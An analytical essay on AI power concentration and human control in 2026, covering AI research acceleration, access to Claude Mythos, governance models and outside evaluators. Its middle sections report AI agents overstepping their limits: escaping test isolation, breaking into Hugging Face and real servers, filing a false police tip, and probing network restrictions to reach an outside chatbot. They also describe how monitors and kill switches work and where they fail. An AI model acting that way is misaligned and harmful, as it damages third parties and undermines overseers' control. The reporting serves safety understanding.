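| 1.9 times (main estimate) | 5.7 months |
| 2.9 times (highest estimate) | 8.7 months |
| 10 times (hypothetical) | 30 months |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This is important to Cotra's argument because leads grow most if each improvement in AI speeds up the next. But Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders have to trust METR's conclusion about them.

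Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. This is close to Cotra's figure of ten, but people judge their own productivity badly. In an experiment that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%. AI tools have improved enormously since then, but people may be no better at estimating how much the tools help them.

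In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the share of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks that agents could complete alone rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI's progress also sped up sharply in 2026, but according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation.

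In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam sees these figures as evidence against an imminent intelligence explosion. He argues that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents can reliably complete in real work grew much more slowly from June to October than well-known forecasts implied. He notes that Anthropic has not released comparable data, so his criticism provides little evidence about the company that METR studied.

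The evidence fits a doubling of the pace of progress much better than a tenfold increase. But a doubling is more than some specialists expected. Zvi recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic had to decide who would get access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model was unusually good at writing exploits, programs that use a flaw in software to break into it, and governments and criminals both wanted that capability. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in March that Anthropic was privately warning senior officials that the model made large cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. In an unpublished post, the company described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities.

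Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 but did not release it to the public. It gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. The first group included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. German banks were consulting the authorities and security experts about the danger.

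For a few weeks, Anthropic, a private company, decided which banks and software makers would get a head start in defending themselves, and no law determined its choice. This was structural power if those businesses could not get similar protection elsewhere.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tried to measure how far ahead the model was. It combined about fifteen tests, most of them tests of writing exploits, and compared the scores with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The difference between them was therefore about:

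7 − 3 = 4 months

The intervals overlap, so the true lead could have been much smaller. But Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview broke all the way through one of the institute's simulated networks in three out of ten attempts, which no other model had done.

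The lead in finding flaws is less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organizations exceeded their 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage, and Epoch AI suspects that older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

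Anthropic did not keep its control over access for long. About nine weeks after the announcement, the American government restricted the model's successor, Mythos 5, and officials then took part in deciding who could use it.

### Would rivals stay close?

Four months is a short lead, and some security specialists doubted that Anthropic had even that in practice. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes a researcher with early access to Mythos who said that for months, if not years, AI had been finding more flaws than people could deal with. While rivals are this close, a government in a dispute with one company can switch to another, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Claude.

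Cotra accepts that the companies are close. Her reply is that the same number of months will be worth more as progress speeds up. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* offers an example from hacking, where the British government estimates that AI capabilities now double every four months instead of every eight. At the old rate, a company with a four-month lead would have been 1.4 times as capable as its rival:

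2^(4/8) ≈ 1.4

At the new rate, it would be twice as capable:

2^(4/4) = 2

Rivals might also not know how far behind they are. METR's assessment included three internal Anthropic models that were better than any the public had seen. If companies had to sell any model they use themselves, as Cotra proposes, such gaps would be easier to see.

How long a lead lasts will depend partly on secrecy. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the redactions in METR's report partly because the details could give others "a road map" for going faster. If he is right, competitors could catch up by learning Anthropic's methods. Many employees know those methods, and AI researchers often move between companies.

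A company leading in AI would also need a lot of compute to exploit its advantage. Anthropic rents much of its compute from Google, which builds competing models and could refuse to supply more once existing contracts allowed it. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to outgrow everyone else against their wishes. Google would be better placed because it has its own compute, models and chip designs, although it still depends on TSMC's factories.

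### Factories and armies

To overpower an army, a company would need weapons as well as software, and people disagree about how quickly AI could provide those weapons. Cotra's essay *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published on Planned Obsolescence, describes two views of what would happen after AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists.

On the fast view, AI would improve itself through software alone and become far more capable than people within months. It would then need only months, or even days, to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries. A six-month lead in AI could become a lead of centuries in weapons, and whoever held it could probably impose their will on everyone else. On the slower view, AI cannot improve that quickly until machines also automate the physical work behind it, such as making chips. The world would still change beyond recognition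 within years, but people would see the new factories before that happened.

The slower view seems more plausible for weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which expects a century of technological progress in less than a decade, says that fields with slow or expensive experiments will speed up less than mathematics or computer science. New weapons usually require such experiments. A company would also find it hard to hide an arms industry from the government of the country where it operated, since even a data center needs planning permission and a grid connection.

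However, a company would not need its own army if it could control the government's. The armed forces could already be relying on AI to run weapons, communications and intelligence analysis when that AI began acting on a secret loyalty to the company. The need for factories therefore protects governments less as they hand more of their defense to AI.

### Would the government take over first?

A reader called Linch, commenting on Cotra's essay, thought the government was much more likely to partly or fully nationalize AI companies. The president's officials might then control which models a company released and even what values it trained them to follow.

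Events in 2026 support this objection. Anthropic shut off two models within hours of receiving a government order, even though it disagreed with the reasons. Sergey's *Questioning Power* describes one commentator's view that, in the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic must accept a subordinate position or the government would destroy it or remove its leaders. Sergey contrasts this view with the milder options listed by the policy analyst Dean Ball, such as cancelling the contract or writing narrower rules for buying AI. If Ball is right, officials can restrain a company well before they are ready to take ownership of it.

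But nationalization works only if officials realize in time that a company is becoming too powerful. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated how much the company's progress was accelerating. A government that relied on such reports could be months behind.

It might also have very little time to decide. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this by imagining twentieth-century history at ten times its actual speed. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude. If AI were progressing at ten times the old pace, the technology would advance in those seven months by:

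7 months × 10 = 70 months of progress at the old pace

At twice the old pace, the figure would be 14 months. A government could probably keep up with that, especially if it already had staff inside the companies and a second supplier. At ten times the old pace, it might have to take over a company based on a forecast, before the company had done anything wrong.

Running a company is also harder than taking it over, since engineers could resign or refuse to explain how the systems worked. But the government would start with large advantages, because it could arrest executives and send police into data centers. It would keep these advantages as long as its police and soldiers could act without the company's AI. Nationalization therefore answers Cotra convincingly only if it happens before the government becomes dependent on the company.

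Even if the government successfully took over the company, a few officials would have exclusive access to the most capable AI. Linch acknowledged that this concentration of power would bring its own dangers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar included heads of state among the people who might use AI to seize power. If AI systems replaced soldiers and civil servants, fewer people could refuse a president's illegal order. Congress and the courts might then be unable to control the president, even though the government controlled the company.

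## Do people control the AI systems now in use?

A chief executive or a president could use AI to dominate other people only if the AI followed their orders. In 2026, the leading AI companies reported cases in which their AI agents did things nobody had asked them to do. If companies can't direct their AI systems, they have less power than their money and computing resources suggest, and the same would be true of a government that took over their models. The incidents caused little damage, but they are some of the best evidence of how well people can direct, stop and correct these systems.

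### Agents that went beyond their instructions

In July, OpenAI tried to isolate AI agents while testing their hacking ability, but the agents got onto the internet. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that they exploited weaknesses in shared research systems and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Later that month, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems during hacking tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes them to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, which left the tests connected to the internet. Claude's instructions described the tests as a simulation with no internet access, so it may have treated real systems as part of the exercise. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic blamed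 this faulty setup rather than misaligned goals. It later walked the claim back, according to a list of criticisms reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

A faulty setup explains how Claude reached the internet, but it explains less about the cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which the company published on October 9. These took place on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several. When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the university's server and used it to finish its calculations. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. In other cases,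 Claude obtained public data that normally costs money.

Anthropic calls most of this behavior "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task. This differs from the power-seeking that Carlsmith worried about, in which an agent would gather resources or avoid being shut down. In the university case, Claude was still doing the calculation it was supposed to do, but in a way its developers did not want. However, Carlsmith's argument does start from an agent that treats restrictions as obstacles, and a more capable agent with the same tendency could do much more damage.

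The best-known case involved a Philadelphia police website. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On a page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip from a supposed witness who remembered seeing someone matching the description near a certain street, though the page did not describe a suspect. Claude's instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks it was producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone. A clearer instruction might have prevented the tip, so this case is weaker evidence of misalignment than the university case.

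### How long the incidents went unnoticed

Anthropic did not discover the false tip until September 28, 72 days after Claude submitted it. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until the company told them in October. The police found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and called the delay unacceptable.

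More serious incidents went unnoticed for longer. In July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins. It dates the earliest to April, but it only began the review that found them on July 23, the same day it stopped all its hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth break-in, from January. The company's first search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed a set of tests with internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting records to share with METR, so an outside review helped uncover an incident about seven months old.

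Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records of its models' work. A first scan flagged 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as severe. This is fairly good evidence that such incidents were rare, though it relies on Claude's judgment of Claude models' behavior. Finding all four known cases was a useful check, but it doesn't show that Claude would recognize a kind of misbehavior nobody had thought to look for.

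After the October report, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a new detector. If a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the detector blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also looked for escapes from its sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments for running untrusted software. It found that models had made use of badly configured sandboxes, but none had broken out of Anthropic's own sandbox tools to reach forbidden systems. Anthropic's problem therefore seems to have been mostly gaps that people left. OpenAI's case is more worrying because its agents had exploited weaknesses in a system meant to contain them.

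### How OpenAI stopped its models

OpenAI noticed its next incident much faster but had trouble ending it. On September 20, a research model in training was looking for obscure information in a test that was supposed to be offline. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that when its searches failed, the model probed the network restrictions and found a gap. It reached an outside chatbot, tested it with a simple question about France, and then sent 18 more requests for help with its task. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a second AI model monitoring the training detected the incident. But the automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert.

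That was slow by OpenAI's own standards. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month earlier, the company said that staff should pause a run if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. If the September alert was in this category, they took:

150 minutes ÷ 30 minutes = 5 times as long as the rule allowed

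OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models until October 1. It had already paused some training for two weeks in the summer, after the Hugging Face break-in. These pauses are evidence that people are in control in the most basic sense, since OpenAI could turn its models off and accepted delays to its research to do so. They would be weaker evidence of control over a model that could copy itself to other people's computers, because OpenAI can only switch off the machines it controls.

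In November, the company introduced Control Room, a better way to stop a model. Raj (2026) describes it in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Every research job gets an identification number from a central service. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with the service whether the job may continue. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, the service refuses all further requests from that job, and the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks every job instead of letting them run unsupervised.

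CIOL points out that the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. OpenAI said in August that it aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors found something worrying, and staff then had another 30 minutes to investigate. If every step took as long as these rules allowed, the total would be:

30 minutes + 30 minutes + 35 seconds ≈ 1 hour

Control Room therefore speeds up only a small part of the process, unless a monitoring system sends the order automatically. OpenAI has not published independent tests of Control Room or said how often the company has used it.

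Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimated that it adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Competitors could save money by monitoring less.

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models with no live internet access because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This makes training safer, but an agent that can't reach anything is not much use. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that once OpenAI's employees start using a model, they can give it access to the company's code, internal systems and messages, and to more of the internet. OpenAI then depends more on monitoring and on the model's own behavior.

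California has sued OpenAI over its record. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counted 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". The incidents described here show that OpenAI could not reliably keep its agents within the limits it had set, and that people outside the company bore some of the consequences. They fall short of a full loss of control, because OpenAI stopped the agents and changed how it ran them.

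### Why METR thought the risk was low

Past incidents are little help in estimating how likely a catastrophe is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, tried to estimate this for the models the company had in July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February. The company argued that its models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment it did not know about was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from most kinds of misalignment. It also listed ways it could be wrong, such as models recognizing tests more often than it believed or their abilities changing suddenly as they grew.

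Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

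Their reason matters more than their rating, because a model's limited abilities protect people only until the next model is more capable. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of being severely misaligned, that a misaligned model would have a 1% chance of being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and that safeguards would fail half the time. These numbers are invented, but they give a risk of:

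0.10 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.05%

If a later model is just as likely to be misaligned and the safeguards are no better, but the chance that it is capable enough rises to 50%, the risk becomes:

0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 2.5%

That is 50 times as high, even though nothing about the model's goals has changed.

METR's October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the danger from AI that does AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But it thought those models might plausibly have passed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning, which suggests that AI's limited abilities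 may not be reassuring for much longer.

Newer models may already be harder to manage. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarizes an Axios investigation based on interviews with more than two dozen people. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said that some unreleased models were more capable and harder to control in internal tests, and that some might never reach the public. Outsiders can't easily check this because they can't use the models, but both companies acknowledged delays, which cost them money. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that Anthropic has delayed its development schedule by six weeks and will extend the delay in January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei said this was not a response to any incident. He is also moving more than 100 additional people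 to work on safety and alignment.

Outside evaluators should soon be able to check more of this themselves. OpenAI has agreed to give four organizations, including METR, access to internal models, training data and monitoring systems, partly to meet its commitments under the White House accord. Another of the four, Apollo Research, will study whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions and whether its safeguards would detect it.

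### Can people see what models are doing?

Much of this monitoring depends on reading what a model writes while it works through a problem. A model is much easier to catch cheating if it writes down its plan first. During training and before release, OpenAI therefore checks how reliably its monitors can detect mistakes and unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions.

The monitoring system that OpenAI described in August starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, so they don't depend on what the model writes. If the detectors find something worrying, more powerful AI systems review the model's actions, any reasoning it has written, and the full sequence of events. A monitor caught the September incident, but one success doesn't show how often monitors miss something.

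OpenAI now also monitors its frontier models in most of the settings where employees and customers use them. This helps address Carlsmith's worry that a misaligned system might behave well only in tests, but such a system might also behave well in real use if it expected to be monitored.

### When users hand over their judgment

An AI system can follow its user's instructions exactly and still leave the user with less control over their own life. *Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. The researchers used an automated tool to study patterns without reading individual conversations.

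They counted a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs were false, their value judgments were not really their own, or their actions did not fit their values. In one of their examples, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might lead them to think the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic growth above nature when they don't really believe that, or write a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think.

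Relying on AI does not by itself disempower people. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because they use GPS has lost a skill, but they can still go where they want. Deferring to someone else's advice isn't necessarily disempowering either.

Since the researchers usually couldn't see what people did after a conversation, they mostly measured its potential to disempower. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude could seriously distort a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In the whole sample, that is fewer than:

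1,500,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1,500 conversations

The rates were substantially higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which makes disempowerment more likely but doesn't cause it by itself.

In some of the conversations, Claude confirmed users' elaborate beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner, and Claude wrote complete messages and said when to send them. There was also some evidence of actual harm. A few people regretted sending messages Claude had written, and a common feeling was that "it wasn't me".

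Moderate and severe cases seem to have become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. But this finding comes from conversations that users chose to rate, not from the main sample, and the kind of people who sent ratings may have changed. The researchers could not tell whether newer models were responsible.

The study covers one company's chatbot and looks at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether people are losing influence over the economy or the state, as the theory of gradual disempowerment predicts. A person who lets Claude write their messages can stop. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them, and companies often train models on what people prefer. In the study, even a system trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes rated the more disempowering reply higher. A company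 could therefore make its chatbot worse for some users by giving them more of what they like, even if the chatbot never disobeyed anyone.

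## Does human control depend on who holds the power?

Whether people control AI depends on which people one means. A chatbot that pleases its users in ways that do them some harm may be doing what its developer wants. Chin and colleagues point out that the answer also depends on the level of control. In one of their examples, a truck driver steals the goods he has agreed to deliver. He still controls the truck, but his employer has lost control of its deliveries.

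During the war on Iran, the Pentagon directed Claude, and Anthropic could not see what Claude was doing. American voters had no say in any particular use, but they could elect a Congress that would restrict such uses. That gives them indirect control, as long as officials obey laws they dislike.

One party can gain control without taking it from another. When OpenAI built a faster way to stop its models, nobody else lost anything, and the public became a little safer. Sometimes, though, one party's gain reduces another's control. Voters can remove a government that ignores them, and a government can restrict what voters say. Chin and colleagues note that AI could help people in power shift the balance between government and voters in their own favor.

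Everyone can also lose control of technology at once. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, both companies lost control of some of their systems, and no other person gained it. Shared failures become more likely when many organizations depend on the same few suppliers. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, which let a business build a model into its own software. A serious flaw in one popular model could disrupt thousands of businesses at once.

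In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) count some AI systems as a fourth holder of power, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They argue that these systems already make important decisions, such as who gets a loan, with little human involvement, but don't claim that the systems are conscious. They want checks and balances among all four. Counting AI systems as holders of power makes sense when companies can't reliably direct them, but when a company can, it might give the company an excuse to blame its software for its own choices.

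### Four ways to organize AI development

Who ends up in control depends partly on how many organizations can build the most capable AI. Four arrangements are possible, and each has its own weakness:

| Arrangement | Pressure to race | Ability to stop | Accountability to the public | Danger of a seizure of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading company | Low at home, but investors and foreign rivals remain | High for its executives | Low, unless the government can overrule them | High |
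| Several rival companies | High | Low without an agreement or a law | Moderate, if customers and governments can switch | Lower while the rivals stay close |
| A state project | Low at home, possibly higher between countries | High for the head of government | Depends on elections, courts and secrecy | High |
| Open models | High, with many developers | Almost none after publication | Anyone can inspect a model, but nobody answers for all its uses | Low for a monopoly, though more people can misuse AI |

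A company far ahead of everyone else could afford to slow down, but it might not want to. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $518 billion or more over the coming decade, and says the company cannot cancel about 80% of them:

0.80 × $518 billion ≈ $414 billion

Anthropic would owe this money even if its own safety researchers asked for a pause. The contracts therefore discourage a pause, but they don't rule one out, because Anthropic could still earn revenue from its existing models. If Cotra is right about how fast a lead could grow, the government might no longer be able to force a pause.

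Companies in a close race push one another to hurry, because one that pauses may lose customers and investors. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies had to slow down. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, but warned that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult. Antitrust law often forbids competitors to agree on how much they will produce, so the companies would need the government's help.

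Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei. But Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi called the idea a "Cold War playbook". Executives cannot end a race that governments see as a contest between countries, though each can still slow their own company.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that the commercial race is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A slowdown that applied to everyone could help the leader stay in front, so Amodei could be sincere and still benefit from it.

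Competition can also make companies safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asked new employees who had joined because of a particular safety practice to give that reason to the companies they had turned down, and that those companies then became more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

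Access for outside evaluators is a good test of his theory. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to give them the same access as employees soon after Amodei did. But *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds that the agreements OpenAI signed in November fell short of this. In this case, competition led OpenAI to make the promise but not yet to fully carry it out.

Competition between companies doesn't automatically make AI accountable to the public either. Marciniak argues that people need a practical way to contest decisions, and that having another product available is not enough. Job applicants, for example, don't choose which company's AI reads their applications.

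### Government projects and open models

A government could take over the leading AI companies or merge them into one project. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not control it. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes government control and notes that every major technological revolution has led to calls for it. That history is a reason for caution, but some of those calls were right, and few people wish that governments had left nuclear weapons to private companies.

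Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers how a single project would affect the race with China. Pooling American computing power could lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time to pause later. But ending the race between companies could intensify the race with China, which might pool its own computing power, try harder to steal American models, or blockade Taiwan. An American government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically harder to slow down.

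Voters can remove a government, but they can judge only what they know about. The United States built the atomic bomb in such secrecy that Vice President Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Secrecy in an AI project would also make it easier to hide that a model serves the interests of a few people, because fewer outsiders would have the expertise to discover it.

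Forethought's *AGI and World Government* examines a scenario in which the first project to build AGI leads to a world government. It recommends that a coalition of democratic countries run such a project, with a fixed share of the votes for each country and a time limit on the project. No single president could command it. But when the time limit expired, the coalition would have to give up enormous power voluntarily, and there might be nobody outside it strong enough to force it to.

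Open models spread power the most widely. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can run and modify the model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that developers outside the top 20 increased their share of downloads from 20% to more than 50%, while the shares of Google, Meta and OpenAI fell. Downloads are a poor measure of power, however, because someone with a data center can run far more copies of a model than someone without one.

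Open models also make it much harder to correct a mistake. Nobody can recall a model from every computer that holds a copy, and users can train away its safeguards.

### Fewer developers or more?

Reducing the number of developers makes it easier for them to be careful, but gives more power to those that remain. An invented example shows how these effects can cancel out. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by losing control of its AI, independently of the others. Suppose also that the chance of someone using AI to seize power is 20% with one developer but only 2% with five. The chance of at least one of these disasters is:

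One developer: 1 − (0.95 × 0.80) = 24%

Five developers: 1 − (0.95⁵ × 0.98) ≈ 24%

Now suppose that better safety rules cut each developer's chance of losing control from 5% to 2%:

One developer: 1 − (0.98 × 0.80) ≈ 22%

Five developers: 1 − (0.98⁵ × 0.98) ≈ 11%

Safety rules help much more when there are several developers, because each is a separate source of danger. With a single developer, limiting what its leaders can order the AI to do would be more useful.

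In reality, the chances would not be independent, because developers use similar methods and a flaw in one company's training may exist at all of them. If they all failed or succeeded together, five developers would be no more likely to lose control than one, and the case for having several would be stronger. But racing could raise the risk by making each of the five more careless than a single developer would be.

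Forethought's best guess is that a single Western project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but it calls this very uncertain. It made that judgment in 2024, before AI had sped up AI research as much as it has now. Faster progress makes a race more dangerous and a monopoly more powerful, so it is not obvious whether it strengthens or weakens the case for a single project. Forethought would rather work on measures that help whether or not there is a single project.

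### Cotra's two rules

Cotra considered keeping several companies at the same level, but worried that a tighter race would leave them less time to make their AI safe. She is more interested in two rules that would limit the leading company's power directly. One would require a company to offer outsiders any model it uses internally, so it could not keep its best AI to itself. This rule might also make companies more hesitant to start using a model they could not safely sell.

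The best objection to Cotra's rule is that it would spread dangerous abilities. Anthropic could not have limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations under the rule. It would have had to sell the model to everyone or stop using it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk suggested nearly the opposite, that companies could keep new capabilities from the public while continuing their research. That would reduce misuse but let companies extend their lead without the public knowing. A compromise would be to sell new models only to approved buyers at first, but whoever approved the buyers would gain a good deal of power.

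Cotra's other rule would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Internal controls would make it hard for a chief executive to secretly train a different loyalty into them. Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders, and an army of AI systems that also refused them would be little use in a coup.

But this rule assumes that developers can make a model reliably pursue the goal they choose, which they do not yet know how to do. It offers little protection against a misaligned model that only appears to respect the law. It also depends on good laws, because it gives a model no reason to refuse a harmful but legal order. Anthropic raised a similar objection to the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses".

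### Who checks the companies?

Someone outside the company needs to verify that it follows both of Cotra's rules. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is not enough, because a misaligned model could do harm inside the company long before its release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. External evaluators who work inside the company can also see whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to warnings. The same access could also help them find a secret loyalty.

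The greatest weakness of outside assessment is that companies control what assessors can see and whom they can talk to. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons, and can choose which employees Apollo speaks to. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, but these terms come from Apollo's own announcement. Assessors can also have too little time. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers spent only six days at OpenAI, with so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

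Evaluators may also depend on the companies for money. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a company they have other significant business with.

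Employees may be afraid to help evaluators. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two researchers whom OpenAI fired in the fall believed they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is true, the firings may make other employees more careful about what they tell outsiders.

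Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators' work "may not amount to much" without enough access, resources and influence over decisions. A law could guarantee access and pay evaluators from a fund that every developer contributes to. But a company could still ignore the evaluators' findings unless someone had the power to delay a model because of them.

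Government evaluators could have that power. The SAFE AI Act would place them inside AI companies. Amodei cites bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee, as a precedent. However, when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, who had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time.

A more serious objection is that these evaluators would work for the president. They would learn which models were the most capable and how each company controlled them, which is what an official who wanted to misuse AI would need to know. An administration could also use safety findings as a pretext to punish a company it disliked. Letting independent evaluators see the same evidence and report to Congress would make such abuse harder to hide.

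### Should the public own the computers?

Public ownership of computing capacity would give people outside the companies some control over a resource AI needs. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim compares this to a dispute over a dam on the Tennessee River. In 1921, Henry Ford offered to lease the dam from the government and buy the factories beside it. Congress turned him down and later created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a public body that sells electricity. Kim reports that some people want the government to manage computing capacity in a similar way. Others propose golden shares, which would let a government veto company decisions that threatened public safety.

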